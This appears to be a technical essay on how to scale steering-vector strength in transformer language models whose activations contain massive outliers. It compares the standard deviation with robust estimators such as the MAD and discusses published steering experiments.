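# Setting the strength of steering vectors when a model's activations are heavy-tailed

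## Steering vectors, steering strength and the outliers in transformer activations

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a language model's activations to change the model's behaviour. Researchers have built such vectors for refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and many other behaviours. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it takes far less computation than further training. The experimenter has to choose how strongly to apply the vector, and a suitable strength depends on how large the activations already are.

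The size of a steering push is awkward to state for a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, because most of its activations are small and a handful are hundreds or thousands of times larger. A few enormous values can inflate the standard deviation, the usual statistical unit, because it squares every value's distance from the mean. "The standard deviation of the activations" also has at least three meanings, and outliers affect them differently.

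### The residual stream and RMSNorm

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and the usual description of it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The model picks its next token from the resulting sum, so editing the stream changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) explains. We write h for the vector at one token and d for its number of coordinates, which is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.

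Layers do not read h directly. They read a rescaled copy, and in Llama and the many models that follow its design the rescaling step is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced:

RMS(h) = √( (h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d )

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h)

Here gᵢ is a learned gain for coordinate i. The root mean square is the length of h, ‖h‖, divided by √d, so apart from the gains every vector comes out with length √d. Multiplying h by ten doesn't change the output. LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. The two methods agree when the mean is zero.

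So only the direction of a steered vector affects the next layer's computation. The effect of steering depends on how far the steering vector turns h, and a steering vector of a given length turns a long h less than a short one.

### Adding a steering vector

The standard intervention is additive:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, a number the experimenter chooses. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built v from a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate, by subtracting the second prompt's activations at one layer from the first's.

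Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with a whole data set of pairs. They took multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite, appended each answer letter in turn, and recorded the residual stream at the letter. The steering vector is the difference of means over N such pairs:

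v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The two prompts in a pair differ by one token, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what they have in common, and averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. During generation, the researchers added αv at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, with the vector added at layer 13, α = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer (the one that accepts changes from developers) from 0.57 to 0.83, and α = −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, α = 1 slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it. Both GPT-4 and human readers rated free-form text as worse at larger multipliers, so the researchers kept to a narrow range.

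Inference-Time Intervention applies the same arithmetic to the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It shifts these outputs along a difference of means, according to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

These α values aren't directly comparable. The activation moves a distance of |α| · ‖v‖, called the step length, and papers scale v differently. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps each vector at the length of the raw mean difference, which depends on the data. Other work rescales v to length 1, so the step length is |α|. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) rescales the vectors for seven behaviours to their mean length within each layer.

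Even the step length is only half of what one needs. Suppose v has length 8 and α is 2, which gives a step of 16. At a layer where activations are 40 long, the step is 40 per cent of the activation. Where they are 400 long, it is 4 per cent. Residual-stream lengths vary this much in practice: *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives up on a single α for its three models because one value would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Raj handles the problem by reporting a relative strength beside α,

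η = |α| · m / r

where m is the common length of the steering vectors at that layer and r is the average length of unsteered activations there.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

An average such as r hides very large differences between tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran short sentences through Llama 2 7B and found that up to four of the roughly 40,000 values at a middle layer were far larger than the rest. They loosely defined a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) later measured newer models in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*.

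| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Tokens affected | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | start token; first full stop or newline | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | start token only | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | start token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 300 | not given | largest value at start token | Raman and colleagues |
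| Qwen2.5 7B | about 9,060 | not given | largest value at start token | Raman and colleagues |

In Llama 2 13B, two massive activations, 1,264 and 781, give the start token's activation vector a length of about 1,490. If a token's 5,120 coordinates followed a normal distribution with the same median magnitude, 0.4, its vector would have a length of about 42. A steering step of length 10 would be 24 per cent of that length, but 0.7 per cent of the start token's. Contrastive Activation Addition adds the steering vector only after the prompt, so it never steers the start token, but that token can still be in the sample used to compute a scale.

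An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is far larger than the others on many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single value at one coordinate on very few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether the two coincide. They used an earlier definition by Dettmers and colleagues, which counts a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 at more than 25 per cent of layers and 6 per cent of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences. Llama 2 7B had 10 such coordinates and the 13B model had 25, and none of them carried a massive activation. The separation looks less clear in GPT-2 Medium. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) saw particular coordinates stand out at every token position, with the most extreme values at the first. The distinction matters in practice because dropping the start token from a sample removes its massive activations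 but leaves the outlier dimensions in.

The numerical thresholds do not suit small models. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia family, nine models with public training checkpoints. The largest activation in the 14-million-parameter model was well below 100 and only 83 times the median, compared with 3,200 times the median in the 12-billion-parameter model. The pattern was otherwise the same, and the researchers dropped the cut-off.

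Published outlier sizes can also differ for nearly the same model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maxima of 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B and about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Raman and colleagues found values near 300 in Llama 3.1 8B. Those values occur at position 0, so a likely explanation is that the lower Llama-3-8B figures come from a sample without the start token.

### Where the massive activations sit

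The outliers persist through the middle of the network. In Llama 2 7B they appear at layer 2 of 32 and stay almost constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) confirms that they emerge in one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks write the extreme values, the additive residual stream carries them forward, and late blocks cancel them by writing values of opposite sign. Panickssery and colleagues steered at layer 13, well inside the range where the outliers are almost constant.

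Outliers nearly always appear at the first token. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at position 0, more than 98 per cent of items produced massive activations there, but the same items rarely did so later in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies a fixed linear map to its vector. This map turns the vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies roughly by squaring. Something similar happens at full stops and newlines, because some early heads attend from these tokens mostly to themselves. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, also found the outliers on start tokens and on tokens with little meaning. About 95 per cent of these outliers fell on attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention.

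Outliers appear at the same few coordinates throughout a given model, but those coordinates vary arbitrarily between models. In Llama 2 7B they are 1415 and 2533, whatever the input. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists 447, 378 and 138 for its GPT-2 model and 788, 1384 and 4062 for its Llama model. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed in their random seed and found no overlap among the top three coordinates. In the run they followed closely, the final three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Anyone who wants to exclude these coordinates from a calculation has to find them separately for each model.

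### Function or by-product

Trained models appear to depend on these values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, perplexity on WikiText (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) went from 5.47 to infinity. When they instead set the four to their average over 100 sequences, perplexity stayed at 5.47. Since removing the variation in the values had no effect on perplexity, they concluded that the massive activations work as constant bias terms.

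There are several explanations of what the constants do. One is that an attention head must spread weights that sum to one over the tokens it can see, even when none is relevant, and a token with a massive activation can take the surplus weight. An and colleagues interpret the outliers as scaling factors that let a head reduce its own update in a given context. McClendon and colleagues offer an explanation based on training. Normalisation removes the size of h on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it scales the gradient in proportion to 1/RMS(h), so a large h dampens the gradients at a token where many converge.

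However, there is good evidence that models can be trained without these outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. Moving normalisation onto the queries and keys of attention reduced the largest activation to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0, and left attention sinks almost unchanged. Switching off weight decay, a routine training setting that shrinks weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and did not improve the model. Kaul and colleagues attribute the outliers to the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size separately for each parameter. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced outlier dimensions by removing the normalisation layers and compensating for their loss,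 with equal performance in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that the outliers serve a function. The study split the residual stream into a scratch channel and a protected channel, with only the protected channel feeding the output. If outliers arose only because one stream had to serve as both scratch space and output, the protected channel should not have developed any. It still developed one at the start token, smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated on that token. However, the models had only 160 and 290 million parameters, and at the larger size, normalising queries and keys in a comparison model removed the start-token concentration without clearly worsening perplexity. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against that one explanation than evidence that a transformer must have outliers.

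Most plausibly, ordinary training produces the outliers and the network then comes to rely on them, although other training choices would have provided the same function with less extreme activations. Someone steering a released model has to work with the outliers it already has. Their size depends a good deal on training settings, such as weight decay, that are unrelated to the behaviour being steered.

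### Kurtosis and the three standard deviations

The usual measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance:

κ = mean[(x − μ)⁴] / (mean[(x − μ)²])²

Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed data and higher for data with heavier tails. Some authors subtract 3 and report the result as "excess" kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models for comparison and found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

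Kurtosis values depend on which numbers are averaged. Kaul et al. use all the coordinates of one token's vector, so their kurtosis approaches d, the number of coordinates, if one coordinate dominates. He et al. first compute the root mean square of each coordinate over many tokens, then calculate the kurtosis of those values across coordinates. The result is 1 when all the values are equal and d when one dominates. Neither measure describes the distribution of activations along a steering direction, so a kurtosis in the hundreds is not enough by itself to show that a rule for steering strength will fail.

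The standard deviation has the same ambiguity. The activations at one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate.

The standard deviation across the coordinates of one vector, taken along a row, is the σ in LayerNorm. When the coordinates have a mean near zero, it is approximately ‖h‖/√d, so a step measured in units of this standard deviation scales with the activation's length. It is about 21 for the start token of Llama 2 13B and 0.6 for the idealised ordinary token above.

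Taking the standard deviation down each column measures one coordinate's spread across tokens and gives d numbers in total. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports the largest of these at each layer. A coordinate can have enormous values and still have a modest spread, because the standard deviation subtracts the mean. At the start token of Llama 2 13B, for example, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation averaged −1,277.5 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. The spread becomes large when start tokens are mixed with ordinary ones.

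The spread of the projection collapses each row to a single number first. With u = v/‖v‖, the projection of h is u · h, the position of the activation along the steering direction, and the standard deviation is taken over a calibration set, the inputs and token positions chosen for the estimate. In terms of the covariance matrix Σ of the columns,

σ² = uᵀΣu

so an outlier coordinate contributes according to the weight that u gives it.

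A toy case with two coordinates shows how much the three spreads can differ. Let three tokens have the vectors (100, 1), (0, 3) and (0, −1), and let the steering direction lie along the second coordinate. The spread is 49.5 across the coordinates of the first token, 47.1 for the first coordinate across tokens, and 1.6 for the projection. Tilting the steering direction slightly, to (0.1, 0.995), raises the spread of the projection to 5.0. Real activations can be this lopsided. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), massive activations make the length of one token's vector dominate the whole table of activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found layers in which one or two directions account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance.

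### Which unit of strength?

An experimenter therefore needs a unit of strength, a scale that converts α into a step length, and there are four main candidates:

- The standard deviation of the projection makes α = 2 a move of two standard deviations along the steering direction.
- A robust estimator, such as the median distance from the median, keeps that logic but limits the influence of a few extreme values.
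- Activation length or angle sets the push as a fraction of ‖h‖, or as the number of degrees through which h turns.
- The effect on the model's output sets the push by how far the next-token probabilities move, whatever distance in activation space this takes.

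## The case for scaling by the standard deviation

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, measured each steering step in standard deviations of the projection, and later experiments have kept the rule. They wanted LLaMA-7B to give fewer false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The method steers individual attention heads:

1. Join each question to one of its true or false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and record every head's output at the last token.
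2. For each head, train a linear probe (a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations) to separate true answers from false ones. Rank the heads by accuracy on held-out pairs.
3. In the top K heads, take the unit vector θ that points from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones. Compute σ, the standard deviation of the projections onto θ.
4. During generation, shift the output x of each selected head at every new token:

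x′ = x + ασθ

Each head has its own θ and σ, but all heads share one α. A head's step length, ασ, is the same for every token, so the intervention amounts to adding a constant vector at each layer.

Li and colleagues picked K and α by trying a grid of values on 81 questions, without a theoretical argument for particular values. They scored each setting by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. The score rose and then fell as the steering grew stronger, and they chose K = 48, out of the model's 1,024 heads, and α = 15. They also steered Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

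| Model | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Cross-entropy on web text | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 2.16 → 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |

Steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, calculated from the cross-entropy figures, rose from 8.7 to 11.9 for LLaMA-7B and from 13.9 to 28.8 for Vicuna. Stronger steering also produced more replies of "I have no comment", which count as true but uninformative. With the same directions and settings, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other factual tests improved, from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions and from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

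A later paper, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), describes the same method without the standard deviation, so that α alone multiplies a unit vector. Under that formula, α = 15 would shift every head's activations by 15 units, regardless of their spread.

### Whether attention heads escape the worst outliers

Outliers are likely to be milder in head outputs, which Inference-Time Intervention modifies before they rejoin the residual stream. In a LLaMA model, RMSNorm gives the tokens' vectors similar lengths before a head receives them. The head applies a linear map to each vector and outputs a weighted average of the results. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so a value of 2,622 in the residual stream does not reach the head's output at close to that size.

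Surveys of where outliers occur fit this account. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) locates activation outliers in feed-forward blocks and layer outputs, and does not list head outputs among the locations. Raman and colleagues trace massive activations to a feed-forward block. Li and colleagues also sampled only the last token of each answer, so σ excludes the start token's activations.

However, head outputs can have an uneven spread of their own. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) found heads in BERT, an older language model, that put most of their attention on delimiters and similar tokens whose contribution is close to zero. The output of such a head would be tiny on most tokens and large on the few where it does something, so it would be heavy-tailed even without massive activations.

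*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It applies the ασ rule to attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the residual stream to stop a model from abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Steering the heads lowered the rate of these reversals from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. With residual-stream steering, the rates were 41.2 and 44.2 per cent. The effect of head steering changed smoothly between α = −10 and α = 10, while steering the other two sites had erratic effects and often degraded the text.

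An inflated σ in the residual stream would produce erratic results of this kind, but Genadi and colleagues explain them differently. The heads they selected attend to the user's objection, so steering those heads interferes with the information that causes the reversal. The experiment cannot show whether the results were erratic because σ was a poor unit or because the residual stream was a poor place to steer.

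### Arguments for the standard deviation

Scaling by σ adapts the step to each site, so one strength setting can replace 48 separate ones even though heads differ in how widely their outputs spread. If every activation at a site doubles, σ and the step double too, so the step is exactly as unusual as before. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the same idea to compare models. It scales each steering direction to the spread of the concept's signal in that model, so that coefficients between −1 and 1 have a common meaning across models.

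Expressing strength in standard deviations also indicates how unusual the activation becomes. If activations are normally distributed, 2.3 per cent lie more than 2σ above the mean and 0.13 per cent more than 3σ. For any distribution with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a weaker guarantee that at most 1/α² of the values lie more than ασ from the mean, which is 25 per cent at 2σ and 1 per cent at 10σ. Scaling by the length of an activation gives no comparable bound.

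The standard deviation is also the most statistically efficient measure of spread for large samples of normal data. Its relative error is about 1/√(2n) for n independent values, and the median absolute deviation needs about 2.7 times as many values for the same precision. With 40 prompts, the error is roughly 11 per cent for the standard deviation and 18 per cent for the median absolute deviation. This advantage is small in practice, since experimenters usually choose α from a coarse grid.

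Assuming well-behaved data is reasonable for some samples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the differences between paired activations, which are used to compute contrastive steering vectors, had lengths with a roughly symmetric, single-peaked distribution in every data set. These lengths are not projections, however, and projections could still be heavy-tailed.

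The best argument against replacing σ with a robust estimator is that rare values may be real signal. Suppose a concept is absent from 98 per cent of tokens, where the projection stays near zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and present in 2 per cent, where the projection is 10. The standard deviation over all tokens is 1.4, so a step of 7σ reaches the level at which the concept is active. The median absolute deviation is about 0.1 because it reflects only the tokens where the concept is absent, and a step of a few such units would fall far short of 10. The weakness of this argument is that a start-token artefact raises σ in the same way.

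Li and colleagues' own results also give reason to doubt how well σ adapts. They searched separately for the best α in several variants of the method, and the values would have been similar if σ fully accounted for the differences between variants. The best α was 20 for the difference of means, 15 for the probe's weights and 5 for a direction found without labels. It was also 5 when they steered all the heads at once, partly because the shifts add up across heads. If the shifts are similar in size and uncorrelated, their combined length grows as α√K for K heads, which is 139 for 48 heads at 20σ and 160 for 1,024 heads at 5σ. So σ scales the shift within each head but doesn't determine how large the total shift should be.

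Steps of the same number of standard deviations disrupted the model by different amounts. A 20σ step gave a KL divergence of 0.02 along random directions and 0.27 along the difference of means.

### Sparse-autoencoder features at 2, 5 and 10 standard deviations

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well the effect of steering along such features can be predicted in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature and task, they computed the gradient, the slope of the correct answer's log-probability along the feature's direction. They then moved the activations both ways along that direction and checked whether the answer's probability changed as the slope predicted.

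| Step | Correct sign, features chosen by an importance test (756 pairs) | Correct sign, features with the largest regression coefficients (380 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 753 | 380 |
| 5σ | 739 | 380 |
| 10σ | 712 | 379 |

The predicted sign was correct for 94 per cent of the first group even at 10σ. The predicted size was also reasonably accurate. The researchers had decided in advance that the prediction would count as having broken down if the error exceeded half the predicted value for most pairs in three of the four models, and no step on this grid met that criterion.

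This is the most favourable recent evidence for σ as a working unit, but it depends on how Guo and colleagues computed σ. They measured the spread at the final prompt token among prompts with the same task, answer and length. That sample contains no start tokens and no variation between tasks, so σ is small. For the second group of features, a step of 0.25σ changed the answer's probability by a median of 0.02 to 0.09 per cent in relative terms. If the effect grew linearly, 10σ would change it by roughly 1 to 4 per cent, which is still mild. A σ computed from mixed text could be much larger, so a 10σ step could be a much stronger intervention.

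Guo and colleagues also scaled steps to the largest activation they had observed for each feature. At five times that maximum, the prediction was wrong by more than half its size for 65 to 74 per cent of the pairs in the first group. The linear approximation therefore fails at large enough steps, which the narrow σ grid did not reach.

### The standard deviation as a safety limit

Steering by a small number of standard deviations does not guarantee that activations stay within the model's usual range, and Inference-Time Intervention goes well beyond a small number with its α of 15. Its best probe had an accuracy of 83.3 per cent. If the true and false answers form two normal distributions of equal size and spread, that accuracy puts their means about 1.4 overall standard deviations apart. A 15σ step is then about eleven times the distance from the average false answer to the average true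 one. By contrast, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines one unit of strength as that distance between class means and goes no higher than 2.

LLaMA-7B tolerated the larger step. Li and colleagues suggest this is because disturbing a single head can hardly damage the model's fluency or knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that moving activations outside the range of the data can be harmless, but it gives no reason to think that harm begins at a given number of σ. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that two models can respond identically to every activation in a sample and still respond differently to a step in a direction the sample does not cover. No statistic of the activations alone, including σ, can therefore determine what such a step will do.

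*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses standard deviations to check a steering strength chosen by other means. Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B between rule-based and consequence-based framings of moral questions by adding a unit vector, scaled by α = 60, to the residual stream at layer 10. Effects grew steadily up to that strength and became irregular above it. Shi then compared each coordinate of the steered activations with its unsteered distribution and found that 94.2 per cent were within three standard deviations of the mean. Shi takes this as confirmation that the intervention stays in distribution.

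That figure is not very reassuring, because on normal data 99.7 per cent of coordinates would fall within the range without any steering. That would leave about 10 of Qwen's 3,584 coordinates outside it, compared with about 208 here.

The check is also lenient because a step spread over thousands of coordinates moves each one very little. Suppose the 3,584 coordinates were independent and normal, each with standard deviation s. The projection onto any direction would also have standard deviation s. A step of 80s spread evenly over the coordinates would move each by 80s/√3584, or about 1.3s, and 95 per cent of them would still pass. An activation 80 standard deviations out along the steering direction would therefore do slightly better on this check than Shi's did. Real coordinates are correlated, so this calculation doesn't show how far Shi's step went, but it does show that the check could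 not have detected an extreme one.

Outliers make the check even easier to pass. If one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 at some coordinate and the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is about 100. An ordinary token could then move by 250 at that coordinate and still pass.

Shi's α looks very large because the activations are long. Shi reports an average length of about 430 at layer 10, against about 50 in 16-bit models, and attributes the difference to 4-bit quantization, which stores the weights at low precision to save memory. At a length of 430, α = 60 is a step of 14 per cent. If quantization did inflate all activations equally, σ would grow in proportion and the three-sigma result would not change. But Shi did not repeat the experiment at full precision, and quantization may not explain the gap. Llama 3.1 8B, in the same 4-bit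 format, needed an α of only 2 for the same relative step, which implies a length of about 14. Including start tokens in the average could also produce the gap in Qwen. One token with the value of 9,060 that Raman and colleagues measured, among 23 tokens of length 50, gives an average of about 425. However, Shi recorded activations only at the final prompt token, so the average should not include start tokens.

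Checking each coordinate separately also misses unusual combinations of values. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (2, −2) is within two standard deviations of the mean on each coordinate, but about 28 standard deviations from the mean along the direction (1, −1).

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the whole covariance matrix Σ:

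D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the steering strength according to the spread of activations. The method collects activations from prompts that show the target behaviour, keeps enough of the main directions of variation to account for 40 per cent of the variance, and finds the distance within which 95 per cent of those activations fall. At each token it then applies the largest α that keeps the steered activation within that distance. On open-ended text from six models, the method ranked first on average for changing behaviour, with perplexity close to that of ordinary contrastive steering.

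The joint check still depends on variances, so outliers in the calibration set can inflate them as they inflate σ, and it does not cover the discarded 60 per cent of the variance. Vogels and colleagues also found that loosening the threshold slightly improved steering in Gemma 2 2B, so the edge of the observed data was not the best limit for that model, even with a better measure of distance.

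## The case for robust estimators of scale

A robust estimator of scale measures the spread of most of the data, so a few extreme values have little effect on it. It can replace the standard deviation without changing the rest of the steering rule.

### The MAD, the interquartile range, trimming and winsorising

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the projections of a calibration set onto the steering direction. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median, multiplied by a constant:

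MAD = 1.4826 · medianᵢ | xᵢ − medianⱼ xⱼ |

Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745σ of its centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, makes it match the standard deviation on normal data. *LaRA* (2026), a method that looks for signs of contaminated training data in a model's internal representations, uses the MAD to standardise its measurements at each layer. The constant is useful there because thresholds set in standard deviations keep their meaning when the MAD replaces the standard deviation. Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, called the MAD the "single most useful ancillary estimate of scale" (quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026).

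The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. On normal data it equals 1.349σ, so dividing by 1.349 gives a substitute for the standard deviation.

The trimmed variance is the variance of the values that remain after removing a fixed share of the smallest and largest. For normal data with 5 per cent removed from each tail, it is 0.623σ², so the correction factor is 1/0.623, or 1.605. The square root of the corrected variance is the unit of strength.

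The winsorised variance replaces each extreme value with the nearest value that trimming would have kept. With 5 per cent winsorised in each tail, its correction factor is 1.203. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*, use a similar operation to estimate a mean. They find the cut-offs from half of the data, then clip the other half at those cut-offs and average it.

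### Breakdown point, influence and efficiency

An estimator's breakdown point is the share of bad values it can tolerate before they can drive it to any value. The standard deviation has a breakdown point of zero, because one bad value is enough. *Confidence intervals for median absolute deviations* (2019), citing Hampel's work of 1974, gives 50 per cent for the MAD, which is the maximum. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) gives 25 per cent for the interquartile range, since bad values in a quarter of the sample can move one of the quartiles arbitrarily far. *Robust estimators*, an online statistics text, gives the breakdown point of a trimmed mean as the share trimmed from each tail, and the same reasoning applies to a trimmed variance. These figures are for large samples. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) derives the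 exact values for small samples, which are slightly lower. With ten projections, for example, the MAD can tolerate four bad ones.

Influence is how far one value can move the estimate. In a sample of 1,000 standard normal values, changing one of them to 300 raises the standard deviation from 1 to 9.5, and changing it to 3,000 raises it to about 95. The MAD rises by about 0.001 in both cases.

The mean absolute deviation averages distances from the mean without squaring them, but it also has unlimited influence and a breakdown point of zero, as *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) points out. An estimator becomes robust by taking a median or removing the tails.

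Robust estimators of scale are less efficient than the standard deviation when the data are normal. The MAD and the interquartile range both have an efficiency of 37 per cent, so they need about 2.7 times as many values for the same precision. By the standard large-sample formulas, trimming 5 per cent from each tail gives an efficiency of about 78 per cent, and winsorising the same share gives about 85 per cent. Trimming reduces efficiency much less for a mean, because the tails of a normal sample contain little information about its centre but a good deal about its spread. *Robust estimators* puts the variance of a 10 per cent trimmed mean only 6 per cent above that of the ordinary mean.

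Rousseeuw and Croux set out to avoid this trade-off in *Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (1993). Their estimator Qₙ is roughly the 25th percentile of the distances between all pairs of values, multiplied by 2.2219. It needs no estimate of the centre, keeps the 50 per cent breakdown point and is 82 per cent efficient on normal data. The calculation is more complicated, but that is no obstacle for a few thousand projections.

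### A contaminated calibration set

Suppose an experimenter records 1,000 projections, of which 990 follow a standard normal distribution and 10 equal 300. Ten prompts of 100 tokens each would give this mixture if every start token had a projection of 300. The mean is about 3, and the variance is

(990 · 1 + 10 · 300²) / 1000 − 3² ≈ 892

so the standard deviation is 29.9. The robust estimates stay close to 1. Setting α = 2 therefore gives a step of about 60 under one rule and about 2 under the other. Nearly all the ordinary tokens have projections between −3 and 3, so the larger step would take them some twenty times further out than almost any of them starts.

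Shorter prompts make the contamination worse. With 100 prompts of ten tokens, one projection in ten comes from a start token.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency on normal data | 10 of 1,000 values at 300 | 100 of 1,000 values at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0% | 100% | 29.9 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed, 5% per tail | 5% | 78% | 1.02 | 87 |
| Winsorised, 5% per tail | 5% | 85% | 1.02 | 99 |
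| Interquartile range / 1.349 | 25% | 37% | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| MAD | 50% | 37% | 1.01 | 1.14 |

Trimming fails in the last column because it removes only half of the 100 outliers. With trimming, unlike with the MAD, the experimenter has to choose how much to remove, which requires knowing roughly how common the outliers are. Their frequency depends on the length of the prompts.

A robust estimator is unnecessary in this example, because dropping the first token of each prompt would bring the ordinary standard deviation back to 1 with no loss of efficiency. The MAD is more useful when the outliers are hard to locate in advance, as with the full stops, newlines and common words that carry massive activations in some models.

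### Scaling by the MAD in PRISM

In October 2026, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used the MAD as a unit of strength. They steered language models that can call external tools, such as a database query, by adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + ασu

σ = 1.4826 · medianⱼ | pⱼ − medianₖ pₖ |

Here u is a steering direction of length 1, and pⱼ is the projection of the activation for calibration input j onto a reference direction. The calibration set for each of the three smaller models came from 35 scenarios in five languages. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each input, just before the model began to answer, and fixed σ before they searched for a steering strength.

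They then tried magnitudes of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A strength was admissible only if it lowered accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks by at most five percentage points. The selection set had 86 of these tasks, taken from BFCL, a public benchmark of function calling, so the limit allowed four extra failures. An admissible strength also could not raise any of four failure rates by more than five points: malformed output, truncated output, unparseable calls, and text with excessive repetition or unprintable characters. Among the admissible strengths, they chose the smallest whose benefit was within one standard error of the best.

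| Model | Layer | Scale σ | Positive strength α | Step length ασ | Change in BFCL accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 2.75 | 8 | 22.0 | −2.84 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 21 | 2.36 | 1 | 2.4 | +0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 3.54 | 4 | 14.2 | −1.20 |

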